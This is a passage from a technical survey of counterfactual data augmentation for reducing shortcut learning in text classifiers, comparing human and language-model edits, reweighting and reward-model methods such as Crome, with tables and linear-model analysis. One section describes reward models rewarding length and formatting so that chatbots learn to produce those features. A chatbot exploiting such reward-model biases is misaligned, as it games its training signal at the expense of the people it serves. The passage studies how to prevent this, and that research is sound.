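For a classifier trained on IMDb, Jin and colleagues report that AUROC, the ranking score Matton and colleagues used on the biographies, rose from 63.2% to 83.2% on SST-2 and from 61.2% to 74.0% on Yelp. It is unclear which two classes AUROC compares here. Jin and colleagues compare CoBA with a published score for ReAct, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the scores are comparable, they measure how well the classifier recognises that a text does not come from IMDb, and do not measure whether it labels the text correctly.

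### iFlip: checking and trying again

SALAD and CoBA keep every edit the language model writes. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) instead uses a classifier to label each edit. If the classifier predicts the target label, the system accepts the edit and stops. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or the language model's own criticism of the edit.

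With OLMo2-7B, a small open model, a single plain prompt changed BERT's prediction for 58.5% of IMDb reviews and 40.4% of SNLI pairs with edited hypotheses. Repeating the edits in the loop with written criticism raised these rates to 98.4% and 77.0%.

The content of the feedback seems less important. For SNLI premises, the success rate was 50.8% without feedback, 58.7% with feedback listing influential words chosen by a standard method, and 67.2% with feedback listing random words. Most of the improvement may come from giving the language model a second attempt with any new prompt.

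The acceptance rule suits the method's main purpose of explaining a classifier's predictions by finding edits that change them, but it is riskier for training data. A classifier that associates horror with negative reviews might accept an edit that turns the film into a romance and leaves the complaint in place. It might also reject a correct edit because the film is still a horror film. The loop would then select for the shortcut that the training data is supposed to remove.

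Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the accepted edits. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on original and human-edited texts when OLMo2-7B generated the training edits. For SNLI, the added edits change only the hypothesis.

| Edits added to training | IMDb originals | IMDb human edits | SNLI originals | SNLI human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
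| iFlip, confidence feedback | 87.9 | 71.1 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| iFlip, influential words (SHAP) | 91.3 | 90.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 90.7 | 72.0 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| Human edits | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |

The baselines are again very low. An accuracy of 40.9% on SNLI is not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so these classifiers had learned little before the edits were added. With baselines this weak, any useful extra data can appear to reduce shortcut learning.

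The IMDb columns also show that a high success rate does not guarantee useful training data. Written criticism changed slightly more predictions than SHAP feedback (98.4% against 96.8%), but its edits were 18 points less useful on human-edited reviews.

### Human and machine edits compared

*iFlip* describes the advantage of human edits as marginal. That is fair for IMDb, where the best machine edits come within a point or two of human ones. On SNLI, however, human edits of hypotheses beat the best iFlip variant by 14 points on original pairs and 20 on edited ones. The edited test sets somewhat favour human edits because the same kind of editor wrote the training and test texts, but that doesn't explain the gap on the original pairs.

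Flipping the label is harder for harmful language than for film reviews, because a small change of wording may leave a comment just as offensive. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits from Polyjuice, ChatGPT and the open model Flan-T5. Classifiers trained on human edits were the most robust on data from other sources, followed closely by those trained on ChatGPT's edits. A main reason for the gap was that the automatic edits often changed too little to flip the label.

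Human editors can make the same mistake. *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* notes that minimal human edits to hate speech can leave offensive content in place. It also reports that classifiers trained on a language model's edits can outperform those trained on human edits.

The later experiment by Bae and colleagues on sexist statements falls between these results. They used RoBERTa-large with 2,072 originals:

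| Training method | Originals | Human edits | Workplace statements from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 |
| Human edits | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 |
| SALAD | 93.1 | 88.5 | 83.4 |

Human edits did better on the human-edited test, where both methods gained about 40 points. On the other dataset, both gained only 2 points and were practically tied. A classifier can evidently learn to handle a particular kind of edit without becoming much better at recognising sexism elsewhere. SALAD's contrastive training may have made up for weaker edits, so the tie doesn't show that the edits are equally good.

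The two kinds of editor make different mistakes. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* finds that language models write fluent edits but struggle to keep the changes small. Bae and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "Long, boring, blasphemous" and ends with relief at the closing credits. The human editor kept "long" and changed the verdict. GPT-4o-mini changed the verdict too, but it also made the film short and had the reviewer enjoy the "beginning credits". CORE's version opens "I don't know why I hate this movie so much", which is still negative, though it is labeled positive.

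These experiments used GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but the improvement will probably vary by task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter generator with one ten times larger, the success rate of a single plain prompt rose from 58.5% to 92.4% on IMDb, but only from 40.4% to 53.4% on SNLI hypotheses.

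## Edits that change the context and keep the label

Label-preserving edits avoid the work of assigning and checking a new label, which label-flipping edits require. However, the editor has to know the shortcut and change it without altering anything that determines the label.

### Swapping words from a list

The simplest editors swap words using a list of pairs. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an early program that uses 124 gendered pairs to turn sentences like "the woman cleaned the kitchen" into "the man cleaned the kitchen" and adds the new sentences to the training text.

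In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) used such swaps to train classifiers on 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. Words for women were more common in the sexist tweets, and a classifier trained on the original tweets labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. The researchers added gender-swapped tweets to the training data and tested the classifiers on 1,152 template sentences, half about men and half about women.

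For one recurrent network, the false-positive rates for men and women became much more similar. A measure of how far they differ from the overall rate fell from 0.254 to 0.040, while AUROC on ordinary tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.879. The network was still bad at telling abusive template sentences from harmless ones, with AUROC on the templates rising only from 0.633 to 0.657.

Swapping gendered words from a fixed list can produce errors. "Her" can correspond to "his" or "him", so a program needs grammatical information to turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". Names cause another problem, because swapping every gendered word in a passage about Queen Elizabeth produces a king called Elizabeth. An early fix was to leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, but this also leaves the shortcut in those sentences. A later fix swaps first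 names too, pairing names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), that method also replaces about half of the texts with their edited versions, instead of adding an edited copy of every text.

Such errors may be fairly rare. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), a manual check found errors in 22 of 500 swapped sentences (4.4%). Most were mismatches between names and pronouns, such as "she" for a baseball pitcher named Onelki Garcia.

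A more serious problem is that a grammatical swap can still change the correct label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Those two sentences should have the same label, but "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should not, because only the first uses an identity as an insult. The swapped tweets of Park and colleagues may have the same problem, since an insult that is sexist when aimed at women may not be sexist when aimed at men.

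Garg and colleagues suggest requiring equal predictions only for comments that people labelled non-toxic, since changing the identity mentioned in a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic. This seems sensible, but it doesn't prevent a classifier from scoring toxic comments differently depending on which identity they mention.

Lists also miss words associated with the listed word. The natural counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", but a program that swaps only the first word leaves "church" as a clue.

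### What another caregiver would have written

Writing style can also be a shortcut, but no list can capture it. In clinical notes, the shortcut arises because hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. A caregiver's style then predicts the diagnosis, but only in that hospital. In their 2023 paper on data augmentation, Feder and colleagues try to estimate the notes that other caregivers would have written about the same patients.

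A language model that is simply asked to imitate a caregiver may copy details of that caregiver's patients along with the writing style. Suppose caregiver B mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, while caregiver A rarely records it. A model that has learned B's style from B's notes may invent a blood pressure reading when it rewrites a note by A.

The remedy is to use other hospital records, such as medications, lab results and vital signs. This works only if, among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. If hospitals also assign patients for reasons that the records don't show, the estimated style will partly reflect those reasons.

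Feder and colleagues use the records in two ways, the first of which is matching. The system finds notes by caregiver B about patients with similar records and the same label, then prompts a language model to rewrite caregiver A's note in the style of those notes.

The second is difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes over time. It relies on the fact that a hospital stay produces several notes:

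1. Take patient $i$, for whom caregiver A wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary.
2. Find a patient $j$ with similar records and the same label, for whom A wrote the earlier note but B wrote the discharge summary.
3. Represent each note as a vector, using a language model.
4. Add the change in $j$'s notes to $i$'s earlier note:

$$\hat x_i(B) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + (x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}})$$

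Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the vector of the earlier note and $x_j$ that of $j$'s discharge summary. The result estimates the discharge summary B would have written about patient $i$. The subtraction removes what was already particular to patient $j$ before B's summary and keeps the change that came with it. This works only if B's summary would have changed the vector in the same way for both patients.

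The main clinical experiments use these vectors, so their edits can't be read as notes. The paper does include a readable example, in which GPT-4 rewrites an invented discharge summary in a terser style. The rewritten note keeps the diagnosis of pneumonia but omits the patient's hypertension and the chest X-ray findings. This is a change of style for a pneumonia classifier, but it would flip the correct label for a hypertension classifier, so keeping the original label would be a mistake.

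### Why editing can need less data than reweighting

Reweighting is a simpler way to break the link between caregiver and diagnosis, since it needs no edits. Each example with label $y$ and caregiver $c$ counts with the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

so rare combinations count for more. With unlimited data, this leads to the same classifier as ideal edits. With limited data, a few examples can dominate.

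Suppose two diagnoses are equally common and two caregivers each write 95% of the notes for one of them. A note with the usual combination has a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and one with the unusual combination has a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10. Out of 1,000 notes, the 50 unusual ones carry half the total weight. The average squared weight, $d$, is about 5.3, so the dataset is roughly as informative as 1,000/5.3 ≈ 190 equally weighted notes.

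Feder and colleagues compare upper limits on how far a classifier's error, when caregiver and diagnosis are independent, can exceed its error in training. With $N$ examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the limits are:

| Method | Upper limit on the excess error |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | $\sqrt{2d\log(1/\delta)/N} + w_{\max}\log(1/\delta)/N$ |
| Editing | $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N} + D$ |

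Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $D$ measures how far the edited notes are from what the caregivers would really have written. (The paper's printed formula for $d$ has the two distributions the wrong way round, which would give 1.8 in the example above. The argument needs the average squared weight.)

A strong shortcut makes $d$ large, so reweighting needs more data. The shortcut's strength does not directly affect the limit for editing. But $D$ does not shrink as the dataset grows, so adding data does not repair the damage from bad edits, but it keeps improving reweighting.

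Upper limits alone can't prove that one method beats the other, so the researchers also ran simulations on artificial data with deliberately incomplete edits. With 600 training examples and a strong shortcut, edits that moved the context features only about 20% of the way to their new values still beat reweighting, but reweighting did better once the training set was large enough. Training with edits that moved the features about 30% of the way gave 84.9% accuracy with 1,999 examples, compared with a ceiling of 93.4% for a classifier that uses only the label-relevant features.

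Editing still requires some of the unusual notes. If B hardly ever writes about a diagnosis, those few notes are the only evidence of how B would describe it. The method needs fewer of them because it can reuse each one for many patients, but it also copies any oddity in them many times.

### Results in other hospitals

Feder and colleagues trained their classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of notes from a hospital in Boston, and tested them on notes from other institutions. In one task, the classifier had to find mentions of medical conditions. On the other institutions' notes, the edits raised precision (the share of the classifier's findings that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of conditions it found) by more than 8. Reweighting and three other established methods for improving out-of-distribution accuracy helped less.

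The most complete published figures are for the smaller task of finding personal details left in a note after names, dates and addresses are removed. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | MIMIC-III (in distribution) | Another institution |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting and an invariance penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 |
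| Language-model rewrites without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Caregiver edits | 79.7 | 71.9 |

The caregiver edits raised out-of-distribution performance by 5 points without lowering in-distribution performance. Unmatched rewrites improved in-distribution performance slightly but didn't improve out-of-distribution performance, so the benefit of the caregiver edits doesn't come merely from having more text. The caregiver edits outperformed reweighting by only 1.9 points, though, and reweighting is far less work.

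The study also tested the matching method on restaurant reviews. One setting used the reviews unchanged. In the other, the researchers selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the overall rating at 0.72, and this correlation changed at test time. GPT-4 then rewrote reviews to resemble others that had the same overall and food ratings but discussed food more or less.

| Training method | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with the food shortcut |
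|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 84 | 68 |
| 1,000 rewrites in the style of random reviews | 80 | 62 |
| 926 rewrites in the style of reviews with matching ratings | 84 | 70 |
| 2,537 rewrites with food mentions changed | 84 | 75 |

The 1-point loss on ordinary reviews is about eight of the 755 test reviews. The 11-point gain with the shortcut is much larger, but the comparison with the other rewrites isn't quite fair, because the best method added more than twice as many rewrites. The random rewrites lowered accuracy in both settings, probably because copying the style of a review with a different rating can also copy some of its opinion.

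### Social bots and constructed shortcuts

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, tested label-preserving edits on classifiers that decide whether a Twitter account belongs to a person or a bot. They created shortcuts by selecting users from three existing datasets. For example, every bot in the training set might post cheerful tweets and every human angry ones. Other shortcuts used sentiment, topic and the human values expressed in the tweets. One test set reversed the link between tweet content and account type, and another had no such link.

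Accuracy fell by a relative average of 32% compared with training on balanced data. This average covers both test sets and two kinds of classifier, one based on text and one that also uses the network of accounts. For the text classifier, accuracy fell by about 50% on the reversed test and 17% on the balanced one. In the worst case, a sentiment shortcut in the Twibot-20 dataset, the classifier had learned almost nothing but sentiment, and its accuracy on the reversed test was 5.1%.

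To repair the training data, the researchers gave the language model DeepSeek a tweet, its sentiment (or other shortcut feature) and its author's label. The prompt asked for a different sentiment with as few changed words as possible, the same sentence structure and whatever marked the author as a bot or a human left in place. They used the rewritten tweets at three levels:

- **Text:** for each user, choose a mix of original and rewritten tweets in which neither sentiment dominates.
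- **Dataset:** under each label, keep the original tweets for half of the users and use rewritten tweets for the other half.
- **Model:** fine-tune the network that turns tweets into vectors on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten tweets, so that it captures what the two versions share.

Zheng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 56%. This sounds better than it is, because relative improvements are enormous when the starting point is close to zero. Raising the 5.1% above to 41.5% counts as an improvement of 715%, although 41.5% is still worse than a coin toss. Plain averages over the three datasets and four shortcuts are easier to interpret. For the text classifier, they are:

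| Training method | Reversed test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| Data with the shortcut | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Shortcut data, text level | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Shortcut data, dataset level | 65.3 | 76.5 |
| Shortcut data, model level | 68.1 | 78.3 |

The best method therefore recovers a little over half of the lost accuracy. That is still a good result for such an extreme test, since no user in the training data breaks the pattern and reweighting would have had no counterexamples to upweight. But neither test set follows the training distribution, so these figures don't show how the edits affect in-distribution accuracy.

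The evidence that the edits preserve the label is weak. On average, the rewritten tweets kept about 70% of their wording, and their vectors were almost identical to those of the originals, but a small change can remove the feature that identified a bot. Bot detection also has its own difficulty, because a human's tweet rewritten by DeepSeek is partly machine-written but still labeled "human".

### RAZOR: rewriting without a named shortcut

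All of these methods need someone to name the shortcut. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, try to do without this. Their system looks for any difference in wording between the labels and rewrites the texts that show it most:

1. It gives each word a weight that is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare in the dataset, and combines the weight with the word's position. The average over all words is a vector that describes the surface of the text.
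2. A text's shortcut score is 1 minus its average similarity to the texts with a different label.
3. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes several new versions of the texts with the highest scores and is told to keep the label. In fact-checking, for instance, it writes a new claim that the same evidence still supports or refutes.
4. In a separate session, GPT-3.5-Turbo checks the label of each version.
5. The version with the lowest score replaces the original, and the process repeats until the labels look alike on the surface.

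Each new text replaces an old one, so the comparison is between datasets of the same size. The edits are looser than those of Feder and colleagues, because a new claim may differ from the old one in content as well as style. This makes the label check more important, but such checks are imperfect. In the human audit by Ravuru and Srivastava, the label had changed in 5 of 50 NLI pairs that had passed a language model's check, but in only 1 of 50 online comments.

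The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after rewriting. The adversarial version of FEVER is a test set without the usual giveaway phrases.

| Training data | Test data | Originals | RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | FEVER | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| FEVER | FEVER, adversarial | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 70.2 | 74.1 |

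Every score rose, but most of the gains were only about as large as the reported margins of 1 to 3 points. RoBERTa gained 2.2 points on adversarial FEVER and at most about 1.2 on the NLI tests. The words "no" and "not" appeared 36% less often in a sample of 500 rewritten claims, which is some direct evidence that a shortcut became weaker.

The in-distribution gains may come from GPT-3.5-Turbo's sentences being more varied than the crowd workers'. This explanation is more likely than reduced reliance on shortcuts, because the ordinary test sets contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Yang and colleagues expected the gains, but they define a shortcut as a set of words that leads to a *wrong* prediction, which leaves out the cases where a shortcut helps.

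CrossAug, which creates label-flipping edits by negating claims, did better than RAZOR on ordinary FEVER, with 90.3% accuracy. On the adversarial set, its accuracy was 63.6%, slightly below that of training on the originals, evidently because it adds negations to a dataset where negation is already the shortcut.

RAZOR's score cannot distinguish a shortcut from label-relevant wording, so in film reviews the system would try to rewrite "superb" as well as "horror". Yang and colleagues tested RAZOR on fact-checking and NLI, where this limitation matters less. It may work less well on sentiment or toxicity classification.

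### Quality and style in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people (or another model) preferred one. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or better formatted, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length and formatting, and the chatbot then learns to write answers with those features.

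*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method that edits quality and style separately. For quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these at a time. The better version gets the label "preferred". These rewrites correspond to label-flipping edits because the change in content determines the label.

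For style, the researchers tried paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions as equally good. But a paraphrase can accidentally change the answer's quality, and the variations it produces don't resemble the differences in style between real answers.

Their preferred solution leaves both answers untouched and changes the question. Suppose that one answer about photosynthesis is accurate and long and another is inaccurate and short. As replies to a question about tax law, both are useless, so the correct label is a tie. A reward model that still prefers the long one must be responding to something other than quality. For a difference $\Delta$ between the two scores, the training penalty for a tie is

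$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. Nobody has to name the stylistic shortcut. The method also reuses the quality edits in this way. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the original question teaches the model to prefer the new version, and the unrelated question teaches it that the extra length is worth nothing in itself. Replacing the premise in NLI with a random one, which earlier served as a test for shortcuts, relies on the same idea.

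The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma-2-9B gave the better of two answers the higher score on RewardBench, a standard test. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

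Crome raised the average by 6.6 points over ordinary training, with almost no change on easy chat questions. Its advantage depends on the model being trained and the model that writes the edits. With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome led RRM by only 1.1 points on average and trailed it by 3.1 points on hard chat questions. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits for Gemma-2-9B, the average was 85.2%.

A second test, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Between RewardBench and reWordBench, its accuracy fell by 19.8% in relative terms, and RRM's fell by 21.5%. Much of Crome's lead on the altered texts therefore comes from being a better reward model in general, and only a small part from being less sensitive to the alterations.

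The style pairs do seem to help, because every variant that included ties beat training with quality edits alone. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the highest score on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style.

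## Label-relevant words that the edits never touch

Small label-flipping edits preserve the context, but they also leave much of the label-relevant content unchanged. Joshi and He give an NLI example whose premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor who needs a contradiction can change "eating" to "drinking", but changing "two" to "three" would work just as well.

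If the editor changes the verb, "two" appears once under entailment and once under contradiction, just like "lady", so the pair doesn't show that the number could have decided the label. A classifier trained on many such pairs may learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers, and then wrongly predict entailment for a hypothesis about three children. Ordinary training pairs would not have taught it to ignore numbers.

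### When incomplete edits do harm

The linear model used to explain ideal edits can also show this effect. Suppose there are two label-relevant features, $x_e$, which the editors change, and $x_u$, which they leave alone, and a shortcut $x_s$. In the original data, each of the three equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. The table gives the least-squares weights and the percent accuracy on test data where the shortcut is pure noise and on test data where it points to the wrong label.

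| Training data | Weight on $x_e$ | Weight on $x_u$ | Weight on $x_s$ | Accuracy, shortcut is noise | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 87.6 | 71.8 |
| Originals and edits of $x_e$ only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Originals and edits of both | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

The incomplete edits remove a good feature along with the shortcut. This improves the classifier if the shortcut is misleading, but makes it worse if the shortcut is useless.

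Joshi and He calculate how much the edits have to cover. They measure a feature's strength by its squared signal, which is the square of its average value under a label when the noise has variance 1. They assume that the shortcut is as strong as all the label-relevant features combined, and that it is noise in the test data. They report that edits do harm if the edited features carry less than about 0.77 of the label-relevant signal.

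That threshold is too high, because the proof leaves out a term. It treats the edited and unedited features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both follow the label. With the term restored, the average squared difference between the classifier's predictions and the ideal ones is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

where $a$ is the share of the signal that the edited features carry. Training on the originals gives 1/6, so the two are equal at $a = 1/2$. The edits have to cover half of the signal, not three quarters.

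Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem "myopia" and analyse it with a different linear classifier. Their formula gives the same threshold of one half and also covers shortcuts of other strengths. If the shortcut's squared signal is $\rho$ times that of the label-relevant features, edits help only when

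$$a > \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

The edits must cover two thirds of the signal when the shortcut is half as strong as the label-relevant content, as in the table, but only a quarter when the shortcut is three times as strong. Edits are therefore safer against a strong shortcut than against a weak one.

Neural networks don't use least squares, but *PairCFR* makes a similar argument for the usual classification loss. Take a logistic classifier $f$, an original $x$ with label 1 and its edit $c$ with label 0. For a feature with the same value $x_u$ in both texts, the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the feature's weight is

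$$\left(f(x) + f(c) - 1\right)x_u$$

At the start of training, both probabilities are about 0.5, so the gradient for the unedited words is close to zero. Only the edited features receive consistent updates.

Fan and colleagues suggest that sentiment has few label-relevant features, so edits cover most of them, while NLI has many. This would fit the better results for sentiment, but they did not measure coverage in either task.

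They also found signs of the problem in film reviews. A RoBERTa classifier trained with edits tended to fail on sentences with complex structure, such as one that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The classifier trained on originals labeled it positive with 99% confidence, while the one trained with edits labeled it negative with 52% confidence. Editors mostly replace words and keep the sentence structure, so "but" appears under both labels even though it shows which half of the sentence counts. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the researchers picked the five published cases by hand.

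### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He tested the idea on the human edits of SNLI. They used linguistic rules to sort the edits into six kinds, including replacing single words, inserting words and changing number words. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one kind. The baseline training set had 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over five runs, on test pairs of each kind.

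| Training data | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number words | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements raised accuracy on word replacements by 4.5 points and lowered it on every other type of edit. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on word replacements by 7.4 points but raised it on deletions, probably because the training set contains both versions of each text, and reversing an insertion gives a deletion. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, possibly because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others.

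Much of the harm in these results depends on which pairs were in the training sets, so they support the theory less strongly than they appear to. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different random samples, training on word replacements or phrase replacements beat training on ordinary pairs on all six kinds of test. Only insertions still did clear harm. Training on them scored 71.1% on the word replacement test, compared with 75.1% for ordinary pairs, and 57.8% on the negation test, compared with 66.8%. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the gap there is about seven examples.

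The harm also nearly disappeared in a larger training set. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, training on insertions gave 80.4% accuracy on word replacements, compared with 79.9% for ordinary pairs alone. Presumably the many ordinary examples kept the model using the other features.

The results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fit this explanation. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training questions with edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. Word and phrase replacements improved accuracy on all five kinds of test edit, while negation edits lowered it on two of them, by 2 to 3 points. A narrow set of edits can therefore make a classifier worse, but mainly when edits make up a large part of a small training set.

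### More data and stronger networks

On SNLI, the edits lost their advantage beyond about 2,000 training examples, but the trend on BoolQ was worse. With about 1,000 examples, models trained on edited questions scored about the same on MultiRC, the other question dataset, as models trained on ordinary ones. Adding more edits lowered the score, which Joshi and He attribute to overfitting to a few kinds of edit. Khashabi and colleagues, however, gained 8.5 points on MultiRC when they added edits to the whole of BoolQ. The large number of ordinary questions in their training set may again explain the difference.

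Pre-training could matter for a similar reason. A network pre-trained on more text can learn a label-relevant feature from a few ordinary examples, so it benefits less from edits that highlight a feature and is harmed more by edits that hide one. This fits Joshi and He's size-matched test on MNLI, where the edits lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by almost 4 points but did not lower BERT's.

Other studies did not find such a large loss. In *PairCFR*, RoBERTa scored 70.4% on MNLI both with the edited set and with the same number of ordinary pairs. Fan and colleagues report that edited data generally beat originals in size-matched tests, except for a recurrent network on NLI. The SNLI edits seem to give RoBERTa little or no advantage on MNLI, but it is less clear that they lower its accuracy.

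### Shortcuts that the editors add

An editor who always makes the same change also creates a new correlation. Joshi and He looked at SNLI pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis. Most of the originals were already contradictions, and adding the edits increased that share. They then tested classifiers on pairs where a negation word suggests the wrong label:

| Training data | MNLI with "and false is not true" added | Natural MNLI pairs with negation but no contradiction |
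|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| Originals and edits | 49.6 | 55.7 |

The second test matters more because its hypotheses have no odd phrase added to them. A loss of almost 8 points on both tests is good evidence that the edits strengthened the shortcut. *PairCFR* confirms the loss on the artificial test, with drops of 5.5 to 10 points across three networks.

The edits also made word overlap a better sign of entailment. This had no visible effect on HANS, but only because accuracy on the half with high overlap and no entailment was below 10% with or without edits.

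Editing only the premise, as Román Jaimes does, avoids adding negations to the hypothesis. The language model's edits to premises could still contain recurring patterns that a classifier could learn.

In hate speech data, editors may add the names of groups to make a text hateful. Sen and colleagues measured how much each edited text helps a trained classifier predict its assigned label. Other things being equal, texts that an editor had made hateful by adding an identity word were easier to learn. Training on them could strengthen the link between identity words and hate, causing the classifier to flag more harmless comments that mention a group. The study did not test whether this happened.

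Text written by language models also contains strong patterns that predict the label. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for SNLI premises. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports 72% for the human-written pairs.

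The 2025 paper also found that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 16 points more than on SNLI itself. GPT-4's hypotheses evidently contain many of the same giveaways as the crowd workers', in a stronger form. Unlike the crowd workers, the models also tended to start entailed hypotheses with "There", perhaps because they copied it from the examples in the prompt. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did well on another's, so using several models would not necessarily cancel out these patterns. These results are for newly written hypotheses, and edits that keep most of a human sentence may contain fewer giveaways.

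### More varied edits

Varying the edits could remedy narrow coverage, even if no single edit changes every label-relevant word. Suppose that in the linear model half of the edits change only $x_e$ and the other half only $x_u$. Both features then get a weight of 0.29, and accuracy with a useless shortcut is 90.9%, compared with 87.6% for the originals alone. The shortcut gets a small negative weight, −0.14, because it still matches the old label in every edited example.

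Joshi and He tested the effect of edit variety by starting with insertions and adding one kind of edit at a time, while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as the variety increased. With all the kinds included, accuracy was higher than with 1,400 ordinary pairs. This is the best evidence for varying the edits, because the amount of data stayed the same.

*PairCFR* reports a similar trend for T5, another pre-trained network, but with a less careful comparison. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 65.2% to 71.0% as the number of edits per original rose from one to four, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone. Training on the largest set beat training on 20,000 ordinary pairs by an average of 3.3 points over five out-of-distribution tests. Almost all of that lead came from a test that targets word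 overlap, and the lead on MNLI was 1.5 points or less.

Combining human and machine edits is another way to get variety. In the study by Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT changed an average of about 12 words in a sexist text, human editors 2.4 and Polyjuice 1.7. A mixture of human and machine edits gave the best out-of-distribution results among the trained classifiers for sexism, but human edits alone were best for hate speech. Many machine edits had failed to flip the label, and the added variety doesn't make up for the resulting wrong labels.

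Developers can also choose the kinds of edit in advance. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) separates edits that act on the concept itself, such as changing the gendered words in a sexist tweet, from general ones, such as inserting a negation. It cites evidence that some of these kinds produce more robust classifiers than others. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) makes label-preserving edits of MNLI using a fixed list of seven kinds of change, including word overlap, negation, sentence length and active or passive voice. A list guarantees some variety, but someone has to know what to put on it. Label-flipping edits were attractive partly because they didn't require that knowledge.

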